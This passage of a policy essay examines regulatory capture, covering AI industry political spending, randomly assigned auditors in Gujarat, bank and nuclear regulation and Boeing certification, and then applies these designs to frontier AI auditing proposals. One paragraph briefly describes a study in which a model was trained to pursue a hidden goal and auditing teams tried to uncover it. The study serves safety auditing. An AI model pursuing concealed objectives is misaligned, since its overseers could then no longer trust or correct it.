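By any of these counts, Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future and lost. But the winner, Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get an opponent of regulation either. On election night he told the companies he would not be taking "cues from either of you." Axios doubted in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that the result would deter candidates from supporting safety rules.

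### The November results

By July, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, as had every candidate backed by Public First except Bores, according to a CNBC report reproduced by Rep. Lieu's office. These records are less impressive than they look, because a network can raise its success rate by giving small sums to candidates who would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how this works for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

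The AI networks grew cautious after the primaries, as the public turned against data centers and worried about jobs. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive general-election race was $4.8 million, to support Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won the seat. Most of the other Republicans whom the two networks supported lost too. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, but it had an obvious interest in saying so, and many of those Republicans would have lost in the strong national swing to the Democrats even if AI had not been an issue.

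Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He may be right about its effect on votes. In 1994, the economist Steven Levitt compared congressional races in which the same two candidates met more than once and found that changes in spending made very little difference to the result. Money may matter more in a primary, where voters can't rely on party labels, but there is no sign that it decided the New York race.

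Campaign money can influence laws without changing an election, and a count of wins and losses misses this influence. Suppose a network spends $8 million against a legislator who wrote an AI bill, and ten others quietly drop similar bills because they don't want to be next. The network would gain a great deal even if its target won. A donation to a candidate in a safe seat can also earn goodwill from someone who will be voting on AI bills.

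### Following the text of a bill

Comparing what companies asked for with how a bill's text changed is a better way to measure their influence. After Anthropic's letter on SB 1047, legislators dropped the proposed agency and narrowed the state's power to sue before a disaster. New York's RAISE Act originally barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version Hochul negotiated dropped that ban, cut the penalties and followed California's law more closely. OpenAI and other companies preferred this consistency to rules that differed by state. These changes did more to determine developers' obligations than any race in November.

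Comparing texts can show that a bill became weaker, but not who was responsible. An early version of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed. The change could have come from a company, the governor's office or a worried legislator. Investigators would need the letters and drafts to find out, as they did with FirstEnergy's edits to House Bill 6. Comparing texts also misses bills that nobody dared to introduce, and companies can weaken a law years after it passes, as utilities have done.

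### Who supplies evidence to regulators

Companies can also influence rules by supplying the facts that officials rely on. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls an extreme form of this "information capture," in which companies submit so much technical material that they gain an advantage over everyone else. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of information capture in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

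Businesses cited fewer sources in their comments than any other kind of organization, and only individuals cited fewer. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. At the same length, trade associations cited 1.7 times as many, government bodies 2.2 times, civil society groups 2.3 times and universities 2.4 times. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

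Tran and colleagues did not find a reliable difference in how often businesses and other commenters cited their own work. They had also expected businesses to do so unusually often, as earlier research on public health comments had found. More than half of all self-citations came from 38 of the 779 commenters. Of those 38, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses.

This is some evidence that AI companies don't overwhelm regulators with research, at least in public comments. But citations are a poor measure of useful information. An agency might learn more from a developer describing a security failure in its own model, without citing anything, than from a dozen academic papers. Trade associations also cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, which suggests that some companies leave the legal argument to their associations.

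The study doesn't show whose comments changed a rule. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research that found no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where agencies referred to public comments. They also note that companies can reach officials in other ways, including lobbying and testimony to Congress. The public can read and respond to comments, but usually can't do the same with private meetings or draft bills.

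## Institutional designs that have resisted capture

Governments can decide who pays inspectors, who appoints regulators and who else gets a hearing, even though they can't stop industries from talking to their regulators. Some of these arrangements have limited industry influence, and the evidence is good for a few of them.

We can judge that evidence by the standard Carpenter and Moss apply to accusations of capture, which requires proof that an industry meant to move policy away from the public interest and helped to do so. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that an observer could look for the public interest in the statutes Congress has passed and compare an agency's actions with what they required. This test works less well when the industry helped write the law, as FirstEnergy did in Ohio.

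Much of the older research falls short of this standard. In 1987 the economists Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that federal safety and environmental rules cost small firms and southern industries more than others, and concluded that larger rivals were using the rules against them. In 1992 W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile companies had stopped asking for changes to a rule on cotton dust, and presumed they liked that it kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that rules also survive because American law makes them hard to change, or because the public supports them. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that every regulation moves money around, so a researcher who looks for winners is almost certain to find some.

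An agency may look independent only because the industry never tried to influence it, so apparent independence doesn't prove that its design works. The best test compares similar companies under different arrangements, using a measure of the results that neither the companies nor the regulator controls. By that test, the evidence is strongest for auditors whom companies don't choose and fairly strong for adding a second examiner from outside the state. It is weaker for consumer advocates and elected regulators, and weakest for separating safety regulation from industry promotion, where it consists of a handful of cases.

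### Auditors whom the plant doesn't choose

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution in the plant's air and water, and reports to the state's pollution control board. Although the rules barred auditors from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the board strike off anyone who filed a false report, each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

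Plants could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200) and paid 24,000 on average. Taking the measurements properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, which means many auditors can't have taken all of them.

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that the researchers began with the board in 2009 on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the old system and gave each of the other 233 a randomly chosen auditor, paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, paying 52,500 rupees per audit to the more accurate half of the auditors and 35,000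 to the least accurate quarter.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the engineers who remeasured found that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of readings falsely showed that a plant was complying. The new system cut that share to roughly 5 percent.

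Readings could also cluster below a limit if an industry had persuaded the regulator to set the limit at a level that plants could just meet. Duflo and colleagues ruled this out because the engineers' own readings didn't cluster there. They also found that audit firms working under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the reform didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

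About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less than the others. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the researchers' own network, puts the reduction at 28 percent. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

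The dirtiest plants made most of the improvement, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, probably because the board seldom took severe action over small violations. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, however, the board threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities more than 70 percent of the time. Honest audits worked because the plants had reason to fear the board's response.

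The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, because the plants in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues think each change depends on the others. An auditor with a higher fee and no supervision could keep the money or share it with the plant. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with some rechecking. And an auditor assigned at random would still skip the measurements if the fee didn't cover them.

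The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. But they followed it for only two years, and they warn that the people doing the rechecking could eventually collude with auditors.

The board's leaders approved a permanent version in 2012 but didn't put it into effect until January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research. Software now assigns the auditors, so officials can't steer a friendly one to a particular plant. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since adopted random assignment in national rules. But the rules leave auditors' fees to later guidelines and also provide for audits that a project's own developer assigns. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in the auditors' authority and in public access to information could undermine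 the scheme.

### A second examiner from outside the state

Most state-chartered banks in the United States have both a state and a federal supervisor. Since the 1990s, the two have taken turns examining many of these banks on a fixed schedule of 12 or 18 months. Each examination ends with a rating from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure). The schedule determines which supervisor examines a bank next, regardless of the bank's condition, so a consistent difference between the two sets of ratings must come from the examiners.

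Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) found in *Inconsistent Regulators* that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners then offset some of these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. The gap between federal and state ratings was widest for management, the rating that depends most on an examiner's judgment. After a federal examination, banks reported more bad loans and lower profits, and held more capital against losses.

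Bank failures were more common in states whose examiners were the most lenient relative to federal examiners. Banks in those states were also less likely to repay the money the government lent them during the financial crisis. This doesn't prove that leniency caused the failures, because a weak local economy could produce both. But Agarwal and colleagues also found that a bank was more likely to get into severe trouble later if the gap between its state and federal examiners had been large.

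"Inconsistent Regulators: Evidence from Banking" found no support for corruption as an explanation for state examiners' leniency, including examiners' hopes of jobs at the banks. State examiners were more lenient when local unemployment was high, and in states that gave them too little money and too few trained staff. By Carpenter and Moss's standard this isn't capture, because the banks didn't have to do anything to get the leniency. But an examiner who doesn't depend on the local economy is a useful check whether or not the leniency counts as capture.

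Before the change, both supervisors examined a bank in every cycle. Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision became significantly more lenient once the two began to alternate. The benefit had come from having a tougher second examiner, and Congress weakened it by introducing rotation to reduce paperwork.

State supervisors disputed the findings, and their association sent the researchers comments on an early draft (CSBS 2012). Two of the four researchers worked for Federal Reserve banks at the time, which gave the states a reason to suspect bias. Harsher ratings also aren't always more accurate, and a state examiner may know things about a local bank that a federal examiner misses.

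Having two regulators can do harm if companies can choose between them. Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, collapsed in 2008 while its main supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, was resisting tougher action by a second agency. The office relied on fees from the banks it supervised, and Washington Mutual's fees made up more than a tenth of the office's budget. A bank that disliked its supervisor could also switch to another by changing its charter. Congress abolished the office in 2010.

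### Advocates and elections

Utility companies can pass the cost of their lawyers and experts on to customers, while few households would hire a lawyer to fight a rate increase. Since the 1970s, most American states have set up an office to argue for household customers before the utility commission. These offices are publicly funded, which removes the free-rider problem that Stigler thought would keep consumers weak.

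In a 2014 article on electric utilities, Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller compared rate decisions in states with and without a consumer advocate. Commissions tended to allow utilities lower returns on shareholders' money when an advocate took part. For example, if a utility with 100,000 customers has invested $500 million of shareholders' money, cutting its allowed return by half a percentage point saves the average customer $25 a year.

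States that create a consumer advocate may already be tougher on utilities, so the office may not deserve all the credit for lower utility returns. Lower returns can also discourage investment that customers will need later. An advocate also depends on the legislature for money and can't stop it from passing a bad law. Ohio's legislature cut its Consumers' Counsel's budget by about half in 2011, and the office unsuccessfully opposed House Bill 6 in 2019.

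Some states elect their utility commissioners, but in most the governor or legislature chooses them. *Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (Besley and Coate, 2003) explains why elections might produce commissioners who favor consumers. A voter who likes a governor's record on schools and crime is unlikely to switch parties because the governor appointed a commissioner who favors utilities, so the governor can please the utilities without losing many votes. In a separate election for commissioner, utility bills are the main issue, which gives candidates a reason to side with consumers.

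Besley and Coate found that household electricity prices were lower in states with elected commissioners. This evidence is weaker than that on bank examiners because few states have changed how they choose commissioners, so the study mostly compares states that may differ in other ways. Lower prices also don't always mean better regulation, since investors may charge a utility more to borrow if they expect commissioners to refuse necessary price increases before an election.

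Elections can work as the theory predicts. In November 2025, after a series of increases in electricity bills, Georgia voters replaced two Republican utility commissioners with Democrats by wide margins. But few people follow most of these races, while a utility has a strong incentive to follow them. The parent company of Arizona Public Service spent its secret campaign money on such races.

### Separating safety from promotion

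From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission both encouraged companies to build nuclear power plants and decided whether those plants were safe. In hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's own experts testified that they doubted its assumptions about emergency cooling systems, which are supposed to keep a damaged reactor from melting. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission. Congress assigned safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

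The new commission inherited the old one's safety staff. Five years after the split, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, and a presidential inquiry found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the regulator's work. Safety improved afterward, but the accident itself gave both the regulator and the industry a strong reason to change. The industry also set up its own inspection body in 1979, because the public would blame every company for the next accident.

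Japan kept its nuclear safety agency inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power until long after the United States had separated the two jobs. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, a parliamentary commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, who had put off safety measures they all knew about. Japan set up a separate regulator the next year. Fukushima is a good argument for separation, but Three Mile Island shows that separation alone may not change much for years. We can't tell from either case how many accidents the American split prevented.

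The U.S. Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 to investigate accidents. The board was originally part of the Department of Transportation, which also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so investigators who blamed the FAA for a crash would have been accusing their own colleagues. A 1974 law made the board fully independent.

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, publishes its findings and recommends changes, but it can't fine a company, ground an aircraft or write a rule. In 1972 a cargo door blew off a McDonnell Douglas DC-10 over Ontario, and the board recommended changes to the door and the cabin floor. The FAA settled for an informal agreement with the manufacturer instead of ordering the changes. In March 1974 the same kind of door failed on another DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people aboard died.

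The National Transportation Safety Board can't issue licenses or penalties, which may help protect it from capture because companies have less to gain by influencing it. Its findings still matter a great deal to manufacturers, who may face lawsuits after a crash, and manufacturers take part in its investigations because they know the aircraft best. In a 1999 study, RAND warned that this arrangement created conflicts of interest. But the board has continued to criticize both manufacturers and their regulator, the FAA. In 2025 it blamed Boeing for the door panel that blew out of a 737 MAX the year before, and also faulted the FAA's oversight of the company.

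### Letting Boeing check its own aircraft

The FAA has long relied on manufacturers' employees to do some of its certification work. Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers at a company, and they reported to the agency. Under a newer system, which Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose and managed the engineers. Boeing was choosing and paying the people who checked its work, as the Gujarat plants did.

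The FAA at first let Boeing approve 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. By late 2016, it had handed over 79 of 91. The plane's new MCAS software could push the nose down repeatedly because of a faulty signal from a single sensor. It did so on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

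A House committee reported in 2020 that 39 percent of the Boeing engineers who responded to a 2016 survey said they had felt undue pressure in their work for the FAA. Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Such deception can happen without delegation, but an agency that does less of the technical work itself is less likely to notice it.

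Aircraft manufacturers had lobbied for more delegation, and Congress expanded it in a law that President Trump signed 24 days before the Lion Air crash, too late to affect the MAX's certification. Whether delegation served the public interest is harder to judge. The FAA's acting head told senators in 2019 that the agency would need 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all the certification work itself. American airlines had become extremely safe during decades of delegation.

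In 2020 Congress let companies keep doing certification work but gave the FAA a say over which employees do it, and outlawed interference with those employees. The FAA had also stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing them in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the other weeks. If Boeing's staff consistently find fewer faults in their weeks than the inspectors find in theirs, the FAA will have the same kind of evidence that exposed lenient bank examiners.

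### How the Civil Aeronautics Board lost its power

The Civil Aeronautics Board licensed airlines and controlled their interstate routes and fares. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications to start a major airline and approved none. Carpenter and Moss think it comes closer than any other American agency to meeting their standard for capture. But they say that even in this case, proof that the airlines caused the policy is hard to find.

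The board had no power over flights within a single state. In California and Texas, independent airlines offered much lower fares on these flights with no loss of safety, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Flying from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost roughly half as much as flying the same distance on an interstate route. The board's defenders said it kept flying safe and preserved service to small towns, but the in-state flights gave reformers a working example of what would happen without regulation, which most critics of regulation lack.

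In 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on the Civil Aeronautics Board. Stephen Breyer, a law professor and later a Supreme Court justice, helped organize them. President Ford appointed a board chairman who favored competition, and President Carter appointed another, the economist Alfred Kahn, who began approving discount fares and new routes in 1977. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978, and the board closed at the end of 1984. The economists Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston estimated in 1986 that travelers were gaining about $6 billion a year, in 1977 dollars, from lower fares and more frequent flights.

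Stigler's theory doesn't easily explain airline deregulation. The airlines were few and organized, most opposed the reform, and the passengers who would gain from it were scattered. *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985), Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk's study of airlines, trucking and telephones, examines why the airlines lost. Economists of both parties agreed that the rules raised prices, and politicians looking for ways to fight inflation took up their argument. Reformers also held key offices. Because the law gave the board so much discretion, Kahn could start to open the market without waiting for Congress.

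After his decisions, the airlines could no longer keep the old system simply by blocking a bill, and some preferred a law with a clear timetable to an unpredictable regulator. United, the largest airline, had already broken with the others because it expected to do well in an open market. Congress also promised subsidies to keep flights going to small towns, which answered the most sympathetic objection. It intended these subsidies to last ten years, but they still exist.

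Crandall (1986), in *Economic Rents as a Barrier to Deregulation*, doubted that economists' testimony could have moved Congress so suddenly. He thought the airlines failed to stop deregulation because their owners had little to protect. The airlines couldn't compete on price, so they had spent the money from high fares on free drinks, roomy flights and better wages. Trucking company owners, whom Congress exposed to competition in 1980, stood to lose perhaps $400 million.

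According to Crandall, unionized workers lost the most from the reforms. Between 1980 and 1984, average hourly pay rose by 14 percent in trucking and 21.5 percent at airlines, compared with 25 percent across the private economy. The unions couldn't stop the reforms because their membership was shrinking and many of them were busy fighting imports. Congress kept the protection in industries where owners had more to lose, such as television broadcasting and merchant shipping, even though the economic case against it was just as good.

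Crandall better explains which industries Congress deregulated. But most airlines fought deregulation hard, which is odd if they had so little to protect, and his account doesn't explain why they lost in 1978 rather than 1968. Derthick and Quirk explain the timing better. Their account implies that a determined official with broad powers can undo a captured policy, while Crandall's implies that the official will probably fail wherever the protected companies are making a lot of money, unless a court steps in, as it did with AT&T.

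### The costs of independence

Broad powers helped Kahn open the airline market, but earlier chairmen had used the same powers to keep it closed. Making a regulator harder for politicians to control reduces the risk that an industry will influence it through them, but it also makes the regulator's mistakes harder to correct.

Critics of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission think the 1974 split went too far. They argue that an agency responsible only for safety is blamed for an accident but gets no credit for a plant that produces clean power for 60 years, so it has a reason to keep asking for more studies. The commission approved no construction of new reactors between 1978 and 2012, but utilities had stopped ordering them during that time because demand for electricity had slowed and construction costs had soared. Congress decided that caution was at least part of the problem, and in 2024 it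 told the commission to rewrite its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power.

Protecting a regulator from capture by one industry also doesn't protect it from other groups. Carpenter and Moss accept that a union or activist group that cares more about safety or the environment than the public does could capture an agency. They also discuss what James Kwak, a law professor, calls cultural capture, in which regulators come to share an industry's assumptions because they spend so much time with its people. A fixed term of office or a separate budget does little to prevent that. Assigning auditors at random might do more, because an auditor who sees a different plant each year has less time to make friends at any one plant.

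An agency that shuts companies out may also make worse decisions. *Regulatory Capture and Quality* uses a mathematical model to suggest that making a regulator immune to capture is not generally the best policy, because the regulator needs information from the industry. The Gujarat reform avoided much of this problem because auditors still went into the plants and learned how they worked, even though the plants no longer chose the auditors or set their pay.

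Legal independence can also disappear quickly. In May 2025 President Trump fired Alvin Brown, the vice chair of the NTSB, and in June he fired Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Presidents had rarely removed members of such bodies before the end of their terms. Presidents could use this power to reform agencies they believe serve an industry, or to help an industry by removing members who object.

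## Applying those designs to AI oversight

On December 3, 2026, the White House announced that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for completing the audits. Each company will hire its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did when their auditors missed most of the pollution.

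### Government power to block a model

Three federal bills would go much further. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a license before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would leave testing to private verification organizations.

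Licensing would be a smaller change than it sounds. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria" (ARI (2026)). Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as an example and thinks officials damaged relations with American allies by improvising. Published criteria would help even people who dislike licensing, because a developer that doesn't know the criteria can't tell whether officials blocked its model for being dangerous or to favor a rival, and has little basis for an appeal.

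The harm from a slow court depends on who has to sue. A developer that is refused a license must sue while its model stays off the market, so delay costs it money. Under the bill that Anthropic drafted, the government would have to sue while the model stayed available, so delay would leave the public exposed to the model's risks. Licensing delays also hurt newcomers more than established companies, because an established company can keep selling its older models for six months, while a newcomer waiting for its first license has nothing to sell.

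The history of trucking and airline licensing suggests two limits on licenses for AI models. Officials should consider only whether a model is dangerous, not whether the market needs another one, and competitors should have no right to object on commercial grounds. The public also needs a way to challenge approvals, since the developer won't. A publicly funded advocate could bring these challenges, like those who argue for household customers before utility commissions.

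### Government testing institutes

The United States and Britain already have government bodies that test models. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), began in 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Britain set up a publicly funded institute the same year but gave it no legal power to demand access to models. Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading developers had still not let the British institute test their models before release, months after agreeing at an international summit to government testing. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies can't buy leniency from a body that taxpayers fund, but they can decide how much access to give it as long as access is voluntary.

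In June 2026 OpenAI proposed making CAISI's tests mandatory for the most capable models. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of the proposal, Khan (2026) points out that oversight would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. The deadline rule would also give any company that wanted weak oversight a reason to lobby for a smaller CAISI budget. Khan suggests that a missed deadline could trigger a short extension instead.

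According to the same critique, the government may not need private auditors at all. Auditing companies are useful when there are too many businesses for officials to inspect, but there are only about five frontier developers. A government team might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent. Its main difficulty would be hiring, because most people who know how to test these models have worked for their developers and could earn far more there. Khan recommends waiting periods before officials can move between the government and the developers, and rules barring them from decisions about former employers.

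### Private regulators that the developer chooses

Ball proposes that the government authorize several private bodies to certify developers' safety practices. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that did would get protection from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused their models. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, had a similar structure. The state attorney general would have approved the private bodies, and certified developers would have gained a defense in court.

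Competition between these bodies could produce better tests, and bad rules from one of them would do less damage than bad rules from a single national regulator. But a developer that disliked one body's decision could go to another, much as a bank could change its charter to get a different supervisor. Ball recognizes the danger of a race to the bottom and includes safeguards against it. The protection from lawsuits increases that danger because it would give developers a financial reason to want a certificate even if they did not want the scrutiny.

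Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a compulsory version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Companies would have to buy oversight from a private regulator licensed by the government. The government would set the required results, let the regulators choose the methods, and take away the license of any regulator that failed to achieve those results. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June 2026 that either private regulators of this kind or a government agency could do the testing.

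Licensing private regulators works best where failures are common enough to count. Suppose a strict private regulator keeps the chance of a catastrophe at 1 percent a year for each developer it oversees, while a lenient one allows 2 percent. If each oversees three developers for five years, the strict regulator has an 86 percent chance of seeing no catastrophes and the lenient one has a 74 percent chance. The government would probably see no catastrophes under either regulator and so have no reason to revoke a license. It would have to judge the regulators by the quality of their tests, which means employing people who understand the tests.

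The table compares the main proposals.

| Proposal | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who can stop a model | Who updates the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The developer | The developer | Nobody, under the accord | The companies and the White House, by agreement |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer for yearly audits; CAISI tests models itself | The developer for audits, the government for tests | Nobody | CAISI, with help from industry |
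| FRONTIER Act | The developer for yearly audits | The developer | The government | The Commerce Department |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The government, which does the testing | The government | The government | The Commerce Department |
| Ball's framework | The developer, from an authorized list | The developer | Nobody, since joining is voluntary | The private bodies |
| Regulatory markets | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | Depends on the powers in the license | The private regulators, within government goals |
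| British institute | The government | The government | Nobody | The institute |

The proposals also differ over who sees the evidence. Under OpenAI's blueprint, developers would publish safety reports but could remove anything they considered a trade secret or a security risk. Khan thinks those categories could cover almost anything, and that the yearly audit wouldn't catch excessive removals because it would only check whether a developer had followed its own safety plan. The remedy is for developers to file a complete copy with the regulator. As introduced in July, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make developers justify what they removed. State attorneys general could also sign up to receive certain reports. That would add a second examiner from outside Washington, and bank regulation suggests that second examiners find problems the first ones miss.

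### Why evaluators may compete to be lenient

A company that chooses its own evaluator can reward leniency without asking for it. Suppose two evaluators each charge $2 million for a review. The strict one finds a serious problem in 30 of every 100 reviews, and the lenient one in 10. Each finding delays a release by a month, which costs the developer $100 million. The strict evaluator's findings therefore cost the developer an average of $30 million per review, compared with $10 million for the lenient one's. Because the developer saves $20 million on average by hiring the lenient evaluator, the strict one couldn't win the contract even if it worked for free. Unless it finds other work, it has to become more lenient.

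An evaluator decides how long to spend trying to get dangerous answers out of a model and how bad an answer must be to count as a failure. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to design tests that measure what assessors want them to. When the science is this uncertain, an evaluator can make every judgment in the client's favor without lying and still defend each one.

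Developers have some reasons to want a strict review. A bank may not trust a model approved by an evaluator known for being lenient, and a company's own managers may want to know whether its model is dangerous. These reasons are stronger for faults that customers would notice than for a small chance of a disaster that would mostly hurt other people.

Most outside testing today depends on the developer's cooperation. The best-known independent evaluators, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, rely on whatever access they can negotiate, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. METR has said that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although some have given it free use of their models. It still depends on those companies, however, because they can refuse access after a harsh report.

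New laws mostly still let developers choose their auditors, as the Illinois audit requirement does. The July text of the FRONTIER Act does too, although neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The largest developers would also face review by an organization licensed by the Commerce Department. The department would have to revoke an organization's license if models it had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless the organization had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored the warning. That gives these organizations a reason to be strict, though a weak one if disasters are rare.

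In Massachusetts, the state Senate voted in July to require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risks. The House version of the bill does not include this requirement, and the two chambers have until January 5, 2027, to agree (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

### Random assignment, pooled fees and second checks

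Under an alternative based on the Gujarat reform, developers would pay into a common fund, an official body would assign evaluators at random from an approved list, and a second team would repeat some of the tests. The strict evaluator in the example would then get as much work as the lenient one. If the lenient evaluator kept missing problems that the second team found, it would lose pay or its place on the list.

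A common fund could also protect small developers. If each company paid 0.2 percent of its revenue, one with $5 billion would pay $10 million and one with $500 million would pay $1 million. If companies hired their own evaluators instead, both might pay the same amount for the same tests.

Random assignment needs a reasonably long list of evaluators. Khan thinks hardly anyone is qualified to audit frontier AI yet. If only three evaluators are qualified and each year's choice is random, a developer has a 78 percent chance of getting the same one at least twice in three years. With ten evaluators the chance is 28 percent. A short list also leaves few alternatives when an evaluator has a conflict of interest, for example because its director used to work for the developer.

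Frequent model changes and secrecy make the second check harder for AI. An engineer in Gujarat could return to a factory a few weeks later and take another sample. But an AI company may change its model almost weekly, as Ball points out, so it would have to keep an exact copy of the version the first evaluator tested. The second team would also need the same access as the first, perhaps including a version without the usual safeguards. Every additional person with that access could leak trade secrets or dangerous information.

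Evaluators' access to a model affects what they can find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. The team that failed could use the model only as a customer would, without its weights or training data. A regulator could grade evaluators the same way, by giving them models with known faults and paying more to those who found them. The law would also have to guarantee access, or developers could defeat the scheme by showing the assigned evaluator very little.

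CAISI would be well placed to do the second checks because it can work with classified information, and repeating a fifth of the tests would take far fewer staff than doing them all. Dividing the work this way also protects developers from a hostile administration, because officials would have to explain why their results differed from a private evaluator's. If the private evaluators proved too few or too lenient, CAISI could take over more of the testing. ARI would instead have the government do the testing at first and hand it over gradually as good private evaluators appeared. That is safer if CAISI can hire enough people, but its June 2026 funding proposal of roughly $100 million a year has to cover much more than testing.

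### Which companies and models the rules cover

Most proposals decide which models to regulate partly by the computation used to train them. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating companies instead, for example those that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research. They point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in September 2024 that outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding. Its training almost certainly used too little computation to fall under SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed that month. A rule based on spending would have covered everything OpenAI made.

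Spending is also easier to measure than training computation. States might disagree about whether computation includes failed runs or the work of generating artificial training data. A company could then design a training run to stay just under the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulators would respond by investigating how companies train their models, at great expense and with little gain in safety.

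A rule that applies only to large companies spares start-ups, but it also misses a small company that makes a dangerous model, for example by cheaply adapting a large open-weight one. A rule that covers only five companies also gives each of them a strong reason to weaken it.

Officials have different powers to revise compute thresholds:

- In the European Union, the Commission can raise or lower the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. It can also regulate a model below the threshold if it judges the model risky enough, and a developer above it can argue that its own model is safe.
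- In California, the Department of Technology will recommend changes to SB 53's definitions each year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them.
- Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would review its thresholds at least every two years and could only raise them.

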